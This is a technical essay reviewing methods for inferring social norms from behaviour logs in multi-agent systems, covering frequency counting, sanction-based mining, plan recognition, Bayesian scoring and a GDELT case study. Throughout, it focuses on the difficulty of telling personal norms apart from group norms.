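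Methods that reconstruct people's plans can be more selective. If the shortest way to the kitchen crosses a white carpet and every resident walks around it, the detour suggests a prohibition, because people in a hurry would otherwise take the shorter route. But these methods need a model of what people are trying to do, and there may not be one for everyday life.

### Permission to ask and to act

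Asking people questions can reveal their expectations directly, which a log of arrivals cannot do. In their review, Alcaraz and colleagues rate communication as relatively safe but complex, because a protocol for exchanging norms has to allow for future norms and still be simple enough for agents of different designs. That difficulty applies mostly to software agents and is much smaller for an assistant that already talks with the residents. Alcaraz and colleagues also expect language models to make such exchanges easier.

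Experiments work where the environment gives feedback, such as a fine or a complaint. When the system breaks a norm in order to find it, other people bear the harm. A simulation avoids that harm, but the system can learn only the norms that the designer put into the simulation.

Some actions can test a norm without risking a violation. In Huang and colleagues' market, the newcomer could find out which rule applied by cancelling a request and asking again, because neither candidate rule forbade this. Such a test is worth looking for before considering a riskier one. Alcaraz and colleagues suggest using observation to generate candidate norms, and interaction to confirm the uncertain ones and to separate personal norms from group norms.

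If the system is not allowed to ask questions or act, it has to rely on differences that arise on their own, such as a newcomer changing her habits. Many of its findings will have to remain candidate norms.

### Groups with many personal norms

Alcaraz warns that some methods can't distinguish personal norms from those of the whole group. He thinks these methods may be unsuitable for his system because it deals mainly with humans, who may hold many personal norms. He also says his system doesn't need a method that handles changing norms, because it would mine norms only once. That reasoning seems hasty, since a group can change its rules partway through the period a log covers.

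The warning applies most clearly to methods that count how many members comply. Alcaraz and colleagues say that counting can work when group norms are dominant and the population is large. A large population alone is not enough. A method that reports a group norm whenever at least 70% of members comply could report one where none exists, if enough people independently hold the same personal norm.

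| Share of people who hold the personal norm | False report in a group of 10 | False report in a group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | About 1 in 25,000 |
| 80% | 88% | 99% |

A larger group helps if the share of members who hold the personal norm is below the threshold. If the share is above the threshold, a larger group makes the error almost certain. An observer can't tell from the log which case applies.

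A reader looking for methods that handle this might use the table in which Alcaraz and colleagues list the answers to their questions for each study. One column shows whether a personal norm can be distinguished from a group norm, with 14 entries of "yes" and 21 blanks. A blank means the study did not address the question, so the answer is not necessarily "no".

Another column covers how to tell personal norms from group norms "with only one agent". The reviewers call this an open problem, yet nine studies have an entry there. The wording may be part of the confusion, since it could mean one observer working alone or a group in which only one member is visible. An observer working alone can still compare many people. If Ana were the only visible resident, we could hardly tell from her entries from this one house whether the rule was hers or everybody's.

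A "yes" can mean quite different things in the original papers. For example, in the 2010 workshop paper *A data mining approach to identify obligation norms in agent societies*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues use their norm identification architecture. The only personal norms an agent stores are its own, which it already knows. It doesn't infer other agents' personal norms, and the design has no place to record that a rule belongs to a particular other agent.

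The table also has a "yes" for Dell'Anna and colleagues' complexity paper, but it lists no method for making the distinction. The paper doesn't discuss personal norms. Its traces are labelled by whether their outcomes were good or bad, and a norm that fits those labels could be a personal norm, a group norm or a rule that nobody holds.

The entry for Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's study of apple-picking agents is blank, which in this case means "no", because their learner assumed that all agents share one set of norms.

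Another reason not to treat the 14 as a shortlist is that five of them, including the complexity paper, are mainly about designing norms or monitoring compliance rather than discovering which norms a group already has. None of the papers that mine contracts, laws, bug reports or conversations has a "yes".

At least two reviewers answered the questions for each study, with a third to settle disagreements. A "yes" therefore shows only that they judged the study to give a positive answer, and doesn't establish the method's error rate or that it works on people. A better way to judge a method is to check whether its output can assign a rule to a particular member. The most relevant experiment would use a group in which many members share a personal norm that is not a group norm, and count how often the method mistakes it for one.

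### Decision table

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Are the records structured? | Count behaviour, search for sequences, or compare explanations | Extract rules from contracts and statutes by their wording; process free text or code a sample by hand |
| Do they name actors and cover each repeatedly? | Estimate each member and the group together | Use pooled methods, which cannot show whose rule it is |
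| Do they show sanctions? | Search for what comes before them, and count different objectors | Compare norms with other explanations, and treat rare acts as weak evidence of a prohibition |
| May the system question members? | Ask about the candidate norms | Look for changes when people, places or circumstances change |
| May it act? | Start with tests that break no plausible norm; risk a violation only where the harm is small and somebody will react | Observe only |
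| Do members hold many personal norms? | Rule out methods that only count; estimate personal norms separately or ask | Counting may be enough in a large group |

Answers further down the table can override earlier ones. For example, structured records make counting possible, but counting can't be the only method if the group's members hold many personal norms.

### Three cases

A warehouse has a structured log of thousands of trips by its 60 robots, with each robot identified. All 45 robots from one manufacturer slow down at junctions, and the 15 from another don't. If the 45 run the same software, their behaviour reflects one decision, so it is much weaker evidence of a warehouse rule than 45 independent decisions would be. A method that only counts robots would still find 75% compliance and might report a rule.

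The operator should record each robot's manufacturer and compare how well a site-wide rule and a factory setting explain the behaviour. Reading the robots' configuration or asking an engineer may settle the question. If not, testing a few robots in a closed aisle may do so. If the log also marks near-collisions, the operator could search for a norm that separates them from safe trips. That norm might be worth adopting, though the robots may not follow it now.

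**An online forum** has free-text records and may have a page of written rules. Usernames identify people, but many post only once. Replies and moderators' notices show some sanctions, but if an offending post was deleted, the record may not show the offence. A sensible start is to extract candidate norms from the complaints and any rules page, and then count complainants instead of complaints. If 90 of 120 objections to long quotations come from two members, the forum may have no norm against them.

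Different boards may have different norms, so the analysis should treat each board separately before combining the results. The system can then ask moderators and ordinary members about the candidate norms. Posting bad messages to see who objects would annoy people and is unnecessary when the system can ask.

Two parents and two teenagers have an assistant that logs when each of them uses a phone. The log is structured, includes each person every day, and shows that nobody uses a phone at dinner. It doesn't include sanctions, because recording family conversations would be too intrusive. The assistant may not question anyone, and the family doesn't want it to experiment.

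Methods that compare people and estimate each one separately can still describe everybody's habits accurately. But the family has only four members, who could all behave the same way without a family rule. If half of all people avoided phones at dinner as a personal norm, four unrelated people would all do so about 6% of the time, and if 80% did, about 41% of the time. The chance is higher for a family, whose members are much alike. A rule might also bind only the teenagers, while the parents follow a habit of their own.

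More months of the same log would not help much, but changes in the family's circumstances could. If the teenagers use their phones at dinner whenever both parents are away, that points to a rule the parents enforce, although the teenagers may also put their phones away because they have their parents to talk to. The assistant can also learn from corrections that people volunteer, such as a parent telling it not to read out messages during meals. Until it has such evidence, it can keep its own notifications quiet at dinner, but it has no good grounds for telling a guest that the family forbids phones.

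## Mining event logs by frequency and sanctions

The simplest method counts the acts in a log and reports as norms those that most members perform often enough to pass a threshold. Other methods start from sanctions and look for what happened, or failed to happen, before someone objected. The family's phone log records no objections, so only the counting method could be used on it.

### Counting what members do

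*A norms mining approach to norms detection in multi-agent systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2012) describes a counting method for a visitor, a software agent that has just entered a community and tries to comply with its norms. The visitor can use the system's log file, its own exchanges with local agents, and what it sees them do. Security rules may block some of these sources, in which case the visitor uses the rest. *Potential Norms Detection in Social Agent Societies* (Mahmoud, Mustapha and colleagues, 2013) calls the central procedure the Potential Norms Mining Algorithm, where "potential norms" means candidate norms.

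Applied to the log of the shared house, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. Formatting puts every record into the same form, such as "Ana, 18:05, comes in, takes shoes off".
2. Filtering removes records with no bearing on a norm, such as parcel deliveries.
3. Extraction counts how often each remaining act occurs in each situation.
4. A threshold decides which acts become candidate norms.

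The last two steps involve an unstated choice between counting entries and counting residents. In both the lax house and the divided house, shoes come off in 80% of entries, so a threshold of 70% of entries produces a shoe rule in both. Suppose the program instead counts residents who comply in at least 19 of their 20 entries. Eight of the ten residents in the divided house do so and none in the lax house do, so a threshold of 70% of residents produces a shoe rule only in the divided house.

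Later work combined the algorithm with the agent's store of beliefs, processes for observing others and updating beliefs, and a check on the candidate norms. The aim was to let an agent revise its norms even when no third party sanctions anyone. Alcaraz and colleagues describe simulations of this larger technique in an elevator, where detection success varied with the environment. In *Development and implementation of a technique for norms-adaptable agents*, Mahmoud, Ahmad and Mohd Yusoff (2016) judged its performance satisfactory but also found that the success rate depended on the settings.

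That is weak support for using the technique on people. It is also hard to identify a norm by counting how often people do something. In a real elevator, nearly everyone faces the doors, and there may well be a norm that they should, but passengers also face the doors to see their floor and get out.

### Finding an obligation from sanctions

Savarimuthu and colleagues start from sanctions. They introduced their Obligation Norm Inference algorithm with the example of an auction, where a winning bidder has to pay for the item. A fuller version uses a simulated restaurant. Customers arrive, order, eat, pay and leave, and some also tip. A newcomer at another table sees a waiter yell at a customer who has just left, but does not know why.

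The designers assume that the newcomer already recognises yelling as a sanction, though they admit that recognising sanctions is a difficult problem in itself. The algorithm then has four steps.

1. It cuts the log into episodes, each containing the events between one pair of agents. One customer's episode with the waiter is: order, eat, pay, depart, sanction.
2. It separates the episodes that include a sanction from those that don't. In the worked example, four episodes out of ten include one.
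3. It searches the sanctioned episodes for events and sequences they have in common. All four contain paying followed by departing.
4. It searches the unsanctioned episodes for the same sequence, and looks at what they add. Two of the six contain paying followed by departing, and in both of them the customer tips in between.

The sequence "pay, tip, depart" therefore yields a candidate norm that a customer who has paid must tip, written O(tip | pay) in deontic logic. "Eat, pay, tip, depart" yields another candidate, that a customer who has eaten and paid must tip. Everyone who pays in this restaurant has eaten, so the newcomer can't tell from the log which norm holds. The newcomer settles such cases by asking another agent.

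Cutting the log by pairs of agents helps reveal when an expected action is missing. In the auction example, agent A wins one item from seller B and another from seller C. A pays C but not B, and B sanctions A. A program that processed all of A's events together would find a payment. The missing payment shows up only in the episode A shares with B.

To find common sequences, the algorithm uses association rule mining, which finds items that tend to occur together in a database, for example that 80% of people who bought nappies also bought beer. In an event log, unlike a shopping basket, order may matter, such as whether someone pays before eating. The algorithm therefore uses a modified version of WINEPI, an existing algorithm that finds frequent sequences of events within a window. The modified version also allows repeated events, in case a norm forbids doing the same thing twice.

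An obligation is harder to find than a prohibition because breaking it leaves no entry in the log. If somebody litters and somebody else then shouts, the log contains the littering. But a customer who is sanctioned for failing to tip has also failed to do many other things, such as order dessert or greet the waiter by name. Comparing sanctioned episodes with unsanctioned ones narrows the candidates to acts that some customers performed without being sanctioned afterwards.

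The method therefore depends on observing people who comply. If nobody observed ever tips, tipping can't become a candidate norm. If the people who tip also happen to order dessert, ordering dessert can become a candidate too.

The method also depends on consistent enforcement. When a customer leaves no tip and isn't sanctioned, the episode counts against the norm. The simulated restaurant has 25 customers who tip and 21 who don't. Suppose they all eat equally often, the tippers tip every time, and the waiters sanction half of the meals without a tip. Tips then appear in 25 / (25 + 10.5), or about 70%, of the unsanctioned meals. One of the experiments used a threshold of 80% at this step. For the share to reach 80% over a long run, the waiters would have to sanction about 70% of the meals without a tip, although an agent with a short memory could observe a share that high by chance.

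### Finding a forbidden act

*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (2013) applies the same architecture to littering in a park. A forbidden act appears in the log, so the algorithm does not need the comparison. It takes the events just before each sanction and reports the sequences that occur in enough of these episodes. In the paper's example, an agent has recorded the three events before each of ten sanctions.

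| Sequence before the sanction | Share of the ten episodes |
|---|---|
| Eat | 100% |
| Litter | 100% |
| Eat, litter | 100% |
| Litter, eat | 50% |
| Move | 40% |
| Eat, litter, eat | 30% |
| Litter, eat, litter | 20% |
| Eat, eat | 10% |

The program builds long sequences out of short ones, which saves work because a sequence can't be more common than its parts. With a threshold of 50%, it drops "move" at the start, so it never counts any sequence that includes moving. It keeps "eat", "litter", "eat, litter" and "litter, eat". With a threshold of 100%, it keeps the first three rows of the table.

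Even at the strictest threshold, the algorithm keeps eating as a candidate for prohibition. Agents must eat before they have anything to drop, so eating precedes every shout about litter. The algorithm measures how often eating occurs in episodes that end in a sanction, but it would be more useful to measure how often a sanction follows eating. Suppose half the agents litter after eating, and somebody shouts at a quarter of the litterers. A shout then follows 25% of littering but only 12.5% of eating, and it never follows eating when the agent puts the rubbish in a bin.

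Comparing sanctioned episodes with unsanctioned ones would expose the mistake, because many agents eat without being sanctioned. The prohibition version doesn't make this comparison and relies on another agent to say whether eating or littering caused the shouting. An analyst with a complete log can make the comparison for both kinds of norm.

### Visibility, memory, windows and thresholds

The restaurant simulation had 50 agents on a 50 by 50 grid: 25 tipping customers, 21 other customers and four waiters. The waiters sanctioned customers who didn't tip, but only with some probability. All the agents used the algorithm.

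Agents could see between 5 and 25 cells in every direction, depending on the run, and remember between 5 and 50 steps of the simulation. They found the tipping norm sooner when they could see further or remember more. With a short memory, an agent may have forgotten the order and the payment by the time the waiter yells. An agent with a fixed memory of five steps took 99 rounds of inference to find the norm, compared with 28 for an agent that could lengthen its memory after each failure. Being able to lengthen their memory made little difference to agents that started with a long one.

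The window is the number of events before a sanction that the algorithm examines.

| Window | Rounds in which tipping was the only candidate | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 event | 5% | About 4 |
| 2 events | 30% | More than 2 |
| 3 events | 55% | Fewer than 2 |
| 5 events | 85% | 1 |

With a window of one event, tipping was among several candidates in 65% of rounds, and the agent missed it altogether in 30%. Each window had only 20 rounds, so the remaining 5% is a single round.

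A window of ten events did no better or worse than a window of five, because in this restaurant at most five events can come before a sanction. Widening the window would hurt performance in the shared house, however, where a resident might wait until the next morning to complain in the group chat about muddy shoes, after dozens of unrelated events. A window wide enough to include the offence would also include all of those events.

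The algorithm uses two thresholds. One sets what percentage of the sanctioned episodes must share a sequence, and the other sets what percentage of the matching unsanctioned episodes must contain the longer sequence. With both at 100%, the algorithm produced nine candidates, although the waiters enforced only one norm. Lowering only the first threshold to 50% produced 37 candidates, lowering only the second produced 35, and lowering both produced 57.

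High thresholds leave the agent fewer candidates to check, but they can miss norms when a log mixes sanctions for different reasons. If a waiter yells at one customer for leaving without paying, the sanctioned episodes no longer all contain a payment, and at a 100% threshold the algorithm loses the sequence "pay, depart" that led it to the tipping norm. Real logs nearly always contain sanctions for several reasons, so a household assistant would need lower thresholds and would have more false candidates to weed out. Grouping the complaints by subject first, where they have one, would avoid much of this.

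The restaurant example is also useful for comparing counting with looking for sanctions. Only 25 of the 46 customers (54%) tip, so a program that required at least 70% of customers to do something before calling it a norm would miss tipping. It would also report that customers must eat what they order, because all of them do.

More data would make such a program less likely to detect the norm. In ten meals chosen at random, it would record at least seven tips about 25% of the time and report the norm by luck. In 100 meals, it would record at least 70 tips roughly once in 1,000 attempts. A threshold of 50% would usually detect the norm, but the program would then also report as a norm any habit that a slight majority of customers share.

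### Shared habits and lone complainants

Personal norms mislead these two approaches in different ways. Nobody in New Zealand expects a tip, but suppose a restaurant there is popular with tourists, and 80% of its customers tip because they think one always should. A program that counts how often people tip would report an obligation to tip. A program that looks for sanctions would find none and correctly report nothing.

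Inferring a group's norms from sanctions goes wrong when one person enforces a personal norm on everybody else. In one experiment in the park simulation, four punishers moved among four societies with 50 agents in all. Two of the punishers objected to littering and two to eating. When a punisher who objected to eating entered a society, agents there began to infer a norm against eating in the park.

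These agents had learned only what a single agent demanded. They were right that eating in that society risked a shout, so an agent that wanted to avoid trouble had good reason to eat elsewhere.

The same thing could happen in the shared house. Suppose the assistant starts accepting complaints and, over a few months, receives nine about shoes in the hall, all from Ben. The algorithm would compare the episodes that led to complaints with those that didn't, and propose that everyone must take their shoes off after coming in, even though the complaints may reflect only Ben's personal norm.

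Leave aside the two residents who wear shoes indoors, since they are the ones causing the complaints. If the other eight were equally likely to see and object to each breach, and each complaint were independent of the rest, the chance that Ben made all nine would be (1/8)⁹. There are eight people who could have been the only complainant, so the chance that all nine come from any one of them is

8 × (1/8)⁹ = (1/8)⁸ = 1/16,777,216

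or about 6 in 100 million. Nine complaints spread evenly would come from between five and six different people on average.

The eight residents therefore do not share the enforcement equally. Either Ben is enforcing a personal norm, or he has the role of enforcer, as the waiters do in the restaurant. Tipping is a norm there even though all the sanctions come from four of the 50 agents and no customer ever objects.

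Ben may have an unofficial role as the person who complains, perhaps because his room is next to the front door and he sees almost every breach, or because the others have got used to leaving complaints to him. If, for a reason like these, each complaint has a 90% chance of coming from Ben anyway, the chance that he makes all nine is 0.9⁹, or 39%. The tiny probability above is evidence against equal enforcement, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right.

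The published algorithm uses names to divide the log into episodes but ignores them when it counts the episodes. Nine complaints from Ben therefore have the same weight as nine from nine people, and the count can't show whether a rule is the group's or only Ben's. If the log records who objected, a simple fix is to rerun the analysis without each complainant in turn. The analysis would still find the tipping norm whichever waiter was left out, but it would no longer find the shoe rule without Ben's complaints.

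A candidate that fails this test can still be true, because a small café may have only one waiter. The analyst would then need to find out whether Ben speaks for the others, by checking whether housemates pass their grievances on to him or whether he also complains about things nobody else minds. The assistant could also ask the other seven.

### When norms change or nobody breaks them

Groups drop rules and adopt new ones, and a mining method has to detect these changes. Counting over the whole log detects them slowly. Suppose people took off their shoes in 90% of the first 100 entries, then the residents abandoned the rule and the rate fell to 50%. The overall rate would stay at or above the 70% threshold for another 100 entries. If the program counted only the latest 40 entries, the rate would fall below 70% after about 20 new ones. However, with a shorter window, a quiet week or a few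 guests can also push a norm that still holds below the threshold.

Alcaraz and colleagues point to another source of delay. When many agents join a group over time and learn by counting observed behaviour, they can converge on one another's early behaviour. Each agent is then partly counting the others' copying, which makes it harder for a new norm to become established.

Agents that look for sanctions also lag behind a change, because they recheck their norms only at intervals. In one restaurant experiment, the waiters stopped sanctioning at step 300 and started again at step 600. Agents that had found the norm rechecked it after 50 steps. They began to lose it at step 400, and all of them had lost it by step 500. Some had found it again by step 700, and all of them had by step 850. Forgetting the norm therefore took up to 200 steps, and relearning it took up to 250.

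In the park, a single departure could have the same effect. One society's only punisher, who objected to littering, left at about step 164, and by step 200 the norm against littering had disappeared. Some of the agents who knew the norm had moved away, and others had rechecked it and found no sanctions. Agents that kept a record of the norms in places they had visited did better as long as the punishers stayed put. On average, 77% of agents had identified the norm with such records, compared with 47% without them.

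Deleting a norm for lack of sanctions is risky. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* acknowledges that sanctions can stop either because the punishers have left or because everyone has accepted the norm and stopped breaking it. In the second case, an agent that deletes the norm may break it and be punished.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how easily the second case can arise. Agents could choose between a society with punishers and one without, and they moved to whichever suited them better. The litterers had gathered in the society without punishers by step 160, and the non-litterers had all moved to the other by step 350. These agents were not using the inference algorithm. If they had been, those living with the punishers would have seen no littering and heard no shouting, so they would have deleted the norm against littering at their next check, even though theirs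 was the only society where it was still in force.

When sanctions stop appearing in a log, an analyst can often tell whether the rule has lapsed or people are obeying it by counting breaches as well as sanctions. Once shoes in the hall are a known offence, the analyst can check the log for further breaches. Ten breaches in front of people who used to object, with no reaction, suggest that the rule has lapsed. If there are no breaches, the absence of complaints is no reason to delete the rule.

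This check works only for a norm that the program has already found. For a newcomer, full compliance hides prohibitions much more completely than obligations. If every customer tips, no waiter yells, so Obligation Norm Inference has nothing to start from. But the tips are still in the log, and a program that counts events will find them. If nobody ever smokes in the hall of the shared house, the log records neither smoking nor complaints about it. Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues (2013), in *Obligation and Prohibition Norms Mining Algorithm for normative multi-agent systems*, extended the search to both kinds of norm. But smoking in the hall and coming in through a window both have a count of zero, so the count alone can't show which one is prohibited.

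## Mining by comparing how well each norm explains behaviour

Never observing an act is stronger evidence of a norm against it when people would otherwise be likely to do it. If three residents smoke and the house has no rule about it, somebody would probably smoke in the hall within a month, so a month without smoking there suggests a rule. Hardly anyone would climb in through a window even without a rule, so never seeing it is weak evidence of one. A method can account for this difference by comparing what people did with what they would probably have done without a norm.

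In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) describe a program that scores each candidate norm by how much more probable the observed behaviour is under that norm than under the hypothesis that there are no norms.

### Odds against "no norm"

The odds of a norm N are its probability divided by the probability of "no norm". When new data D arrive, Bayes' theorem gives

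odds after D = odds before D × P(D | N) / P(D | no norm)

The program keeps the logarithm of the odds, or log odds:

log odds after D = log odds before D + ln P(D | N) − ln P(D | no norm)

Log odds of zero mean that the norm and "no norm" are equally probable, and positive log odds favour the norm.

The program uses odds because it can't easily work out a probability for each norm. Probabilities would require a complete list of hypotheses of which exactly one is true, but several norms can hold at once, and two differently worded norms can be equivalent. In an example from the paper, a traveller can get from a to d only through b or c, so forbidding b has the same effect as requiring c.

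For the shoe rule, suppose residents would keep their shoes on in 20% of entries without a rule and in 2% with one.

| Entry | Probability without the rule | Probability with the rule | Effect on the odds | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes off | 0.80 | 0.98 | × 1.225 | +0.20 |
| Shoes on | 0.20 | 0.02 | ÷ 10 | −2.30 |

Ten entries with shoes off multiply the odds of the rule by 1.225¹⁰, or about 7.6. One entry with shoes on divides them by 10, so after ten compliant entries and one breach, the rule is slightly less probable than it was at the start.

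The result depends heavily on the two breach rates. In both the lax house and the divided house, shoes come off in 160 of 200 entries. With the rates above, that record lowers the log odds of the rule by 60, which is overwhelming evidence against it. If the analyst instead assumes that people would keep their shoes on in 50% of entries without a rule and 20% with one, the same record raises the log odds by 39 and overwhelmingly favours the rule.

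Like the earlier uniform model, the formula uses only the totals, so the two houses get the same score whichever rates the analyst chooses. For the same reason, ten compliant entries multiply the odds by 7.6 whether they come from ten residents or from Ana alone. That is a mistake if people have personal norms, because Ana's tenth entry then adds little evidence to her first nine.

Suppose there is no house rule, but 75% of people have a personal norm and take their shoes off 98% of the time, while everyone else does so 26% of the time. The average is still 80%. Ten compliant entries, one from each of ten unrelated residents, still multiply the odds of a house rule by 7.6. But the chance that all ten of Ana's entries are compliant is now 61% without a house rule (0.75 × 0.98¹⁰) and 82% with one, so her ten compliant entries multiply the odds by only 1.3. Models that give each member separate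 parameters can account for this difference.

### Complaints as evidence

Cranefield and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents that move between the points of a network. Each norm requires an agent to visit or avoid a certain point, sometimes only after passing another. The observer sees the agents' routes and any sanctions, and updates the odds of each norm separately for each kind of evidence.

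The program uses three probabilities for sanctions. In the experiments, somebody noticed a breach with probability 0.99 and, if they noticed it, sanctioned it with probability 0.99. At any step, somebody could also punish an agent for a reason unrelated to the society's norms, with probability 0.01. A sanction straight after a breach was therefore about 98 times as probable if the norm existed as if it didn't. A breach without a sanction divided the odds that the norm existed by about 50.

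The 0.01 is meant to cover malice and sanctions that enforce someone's personal values. This allowance is useful, but it doesn't describe someone like Ben. It assumes such punishments are rare and equally likely after any act, whereas Ben always complains about the same thing.

Suppose the assistant records 36 entries with shoes on, and Ben complains about nine of them. If a house rule would lead to complaints about a quarter of breaches, each complaint multiplies the odds that the rule exists by about 26, and each breach without a complaint multiplies them by 0.75. Together, the 36 entries raise the odds by a factor of about 2 billion.

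Another hypothesis is that there is no house rule and Ben complains about a quarter of the breaches because of his personal norm. If the program ignores who complained, the record is exactly as probable under this hypothesis as under the house rule. The factor of 2 billion therefore shows only that "no norm, and complaints at random" is a poor explanation.

Cranefield and colleagues suggest that a future version could consider who is complaining. For example, it could give less weight to an agent that often sanctions others with a good reputation. This would help if Ben complained about housemates who were otherwise considerate, but not if everyone he complained about also left dirty dishes in the sink.

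### Plans that nobody uses

The other kind of evidence, the route, comes from an earlier method for groups whose members rarely break norms. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, which they first presented at a workshop in 2013, look for norms in the options that people pass over. The observer needs a library of the plans available to everyone. It then works as follows:

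1. It infers an agent's goal and plan from the agent's actions.
2. It generates every other plan that would have reached the same goal from the same starting point.
3. Whatever the agent did becomes a possible obligation and cannot be a prohibition.
4. Whatever appears only in the unused plans becomes a possible prohibition.
5. With each new run, the observer deletes any obligation that the agent did not meet and any prohibition that it broke.

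In one of the paper's examples, travellers go from Aberdeen to Paris under a norm against passing through London. Suppose the only other connection is through Amsterdam, and every traveller takes it. The observer would conclude that travellers might be obliged to go through Amsterdam and forbidden to go through London. If one traveller changed planes in London, the observer would discard both candidate norms.

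In the shared house, this method could find a rule against smoking in the hall even if nobody has broken it. If Ana goes out into the rain to smoke, she could have smoked in the hall but didn't. But nobody climbs in through the window either, so the method would also propose a rule against that. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that the method can produce false candidates when some plans cost more than others or when agents have no real alternative.

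The basic method assumes that nobody breaks a norm. An extended version counts the evidence for and against each candidate norm and keeps those with a high enough ratio of supporting to opposing evidence. It also keeps every prohibition that has no recorded breach, even if no unused plan suggests it, so it would produce a great many prohibitions from a short log.

Neither version keeps track of which agent produced which plan. According to the paper, the runs may come from one agent with several goals, from several agents, or from a mixture. If Ana always walks around the white carpet because of a personal norm, her detours count the same as anyone else's.

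Oren and Meneguzzi describe only an unpublished trial of an earlier version, with simulated drivers on a road network. That version found the norms when all the drivers complied, but it produced many false obligations when it had only a few runs to learn from.

Cranefield and colleagues turned the same idea into probabilities. They assume that an agent decides to comply with some fixed probability, for example 0.99, and then picks at random from the plans that comply. Otherwise it picks from all the plans. If there are four equally good routes to the kitchen, and one crosses the white carpet, the probabilities are:

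- **A particular route around the carpet.** This has probability 0.25 without a rule and 0.99 × 1/3 + 0.01 × 1/4 = 0.3325 with one, so taking it multiplies the odds by 1.33.
- **The route across the carpet.** This has probability 0.25 without a rule and 0.01 × 1/4 = 0.0025 with one, so taking it divides the odds by 100.

It therefore takes about 16 detours to make up for one crossing.

The formula also allows some plans to be more likely than others, which helps with the window example. If people would enter by the window once in 1,000 times without a rule, each entry by the door multiplies the odds of a rule by only about 1.001. But the experiments treated all plans as equally likely.

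### How the methods compared

Cranefield and colleagues compared their method with plan recognition and with the sanction-based mining of Savarimuthu and colleagues. After 20 observations, each learner made its own plans using the norms it had inferred. Precision here is the share of those plans that complied with the real norms. Recall is the share of all compliant plans that the learner would still use.

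| Method | Precision and recall with 1% violations | Precision and recall with 30% violations |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 65% and 96% | 67% and 85% |
| Sanction-based mining | 45% and 5% | 5% and 1% |
| Plan recognition | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |

The other two methods did badly because they inferred norms that ruled out nearly every compliant plan. The comparison probably favours the Bayesian method, because the researchers wrote the real norms in the form it uses, as they acknowledge. Even so, about a third of the Bayesian learner's plans broke a real norm. The scenario had only seven norms, but the learner was designed to be cautious and followed about 18 of the highest-scoring ones, whether or not they were more probable than "no norm".

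The experiments can't show whether the method distinguishes group norms from personal norms, because the researchers generated the observations by running an agent that knew all the norms. The results would have been the same if the seven norms had been that agent's personal norms.

Another limitation is that the program needs a list of candidate norms in advance. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021) replaces the list with a grammar that can generate infinitely many rules. The program starts from a random rule and repeatedly changes a random part of it. It is more likely to keep a change if the new rule is simpler or explains the observations better. After many steps, it has visited the most probable rules most often.

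This search found the real norm in a simulated task where a robot arm moves coloured blocks between zones. The observer had to know how often robots ignored the norm, but it could be watching one robot or several. Searching a larger set of rules therefore doesn't help to show whether a rule is personal or shared by the group.

### A year of international events

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) noted little research on how social norms are inferred, apart from a few simulation studies. In *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020) applied the Bayesian method to records of real behaviour from GDELT, a public database of events that software extracts from news reports. Each record gives the type of event and the countries involved.

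Murali and colleagues used events between governments from June 2018 to June 2019. They grouped events that shared a news source, either directly or through a chain of other events, and then split each group by pair of countries. This produced 513,906 sequences, the longest containing 161 events.

They used 20 broad types of event, such as "consult", "provide aid" and "threaten". A candidate norm could require or forbid one type of event, either always or after some other event. That makes 40 unconditional norms. A conditional norm could bind either the country that performed the earlier event or the other country. With 20 × 20 pairs of event types, two choices of whom to bind, and the choice between requiring and forbidding, there are 1,600 conditional norms, for a total of 1,640 candidates.

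Governments, unlike the simulated agents, have no known set of plans, so Murali and colleagues needed another way to estimate what countries would do without a norm. They used a sequence memoizer, a statistical model that predicts the next event from all the earlier ones. They trained it on all the sequences and treated it as the "no norm" hypothesis.

For each candidate norm, they estimated the rates of compliance and sanctioning from the same data. They counted three types of event as sanctions: "disapprove", "reject" and "reduce relations". They expected norms to govern threats and fighting, so they did not treat those events as reactions to a breach.

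The program found 173 norms that were more probable than "no norm": 154 conditional obligations, 16 conditional prohibitions and three unconditional obligations. These six had the highest scores:

| Candidate norm | Log odds | Compliance | Breaches with a sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments must consult each other | 75,355 | 22.5% | 1.1% |
| If one consults the other, the other must consult in return | 65,428 | 49.7% | 1.9% |
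| Both must express an intent to cooperate | 21,551 | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| If one expresses an intent to cooperate, the other must do so in return | 14,569 | 28.8% | 2.5% |
| If one engages in diplomatic cooperation, the other must do so in return | 13,814 | 18.9% | 3.2% |
| A government that consults must also express an intent to cooperate | 12,092 | 2.0% | 0.9% |

The scores are very large partly because there are so many sequences. The highest is about 0.15 per sequence, so if the logarithms are natural, the norm makes a typical sequence about 16% more probable.

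Some of these are hard to accept as norms. Governments "broke" the last one 98% of the time and seldom faced any reaction. It can still score highly because the program estimates the compliance rate from the data and doesn't assume that most countries comply. Murali and colleagues explain this norm by saying that a country that consults is also likely to express an intent to cooperate, which describes a regularity. News reports of a single meeting could also produce a "consult" event in each direction, which may explain the mutual consultations.

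To test the result, Murali and colleagues compared the memoizer alone with a model that added the highest-scoring norm. Because the standard significance test didn't apply to these models, the researchers used the memoizer to generate 58 artificial datasets of the same size as the real one, all without a norm by construction. Adding the norm improved the fit to the real data but worsened it in all 58 artificial datasets. If there were no norm, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 58, or about 0.017.

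The test is good evidence that the memoizer doesn't fully describe the real data, because a perfect description would leave almost nothing for an added norm to improve. But the missing pattern could be a norm, a diplomatic routine or a feature of how journalists report meetings. The test also covered only the highest-scoring norm, not the other 172.

Murali and colleagues take the sanctions as evidence that the norms are genuine, though they ask social scientists to check the findings. This evidence seems weak because the program counts any later event of those three types in the sequence, whatever it was about. A government might fail to consult another and then criticise it, or face criticism from it, over something unrelated.

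The method also compares each norm only with "no norm", not with other norms, so the same sequences can raise the scores of more than one norm. The two consultation norms in the table each have 115,633 compliant sequences because "both consult" and "one consults and the other consults in return" describe the same events. The two norms about expressing an intent to cooperate overlap in the same way, with 16,384 sequences each, so the 173 findings represent fewer than 173 separate norms.

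Most importantly for personal norms, the researchers removed country names before the analysis and kept only the direction of each event, because they were looking for norms that apply to every country. The program therefore can't distinguish one state's policy from a general norm.

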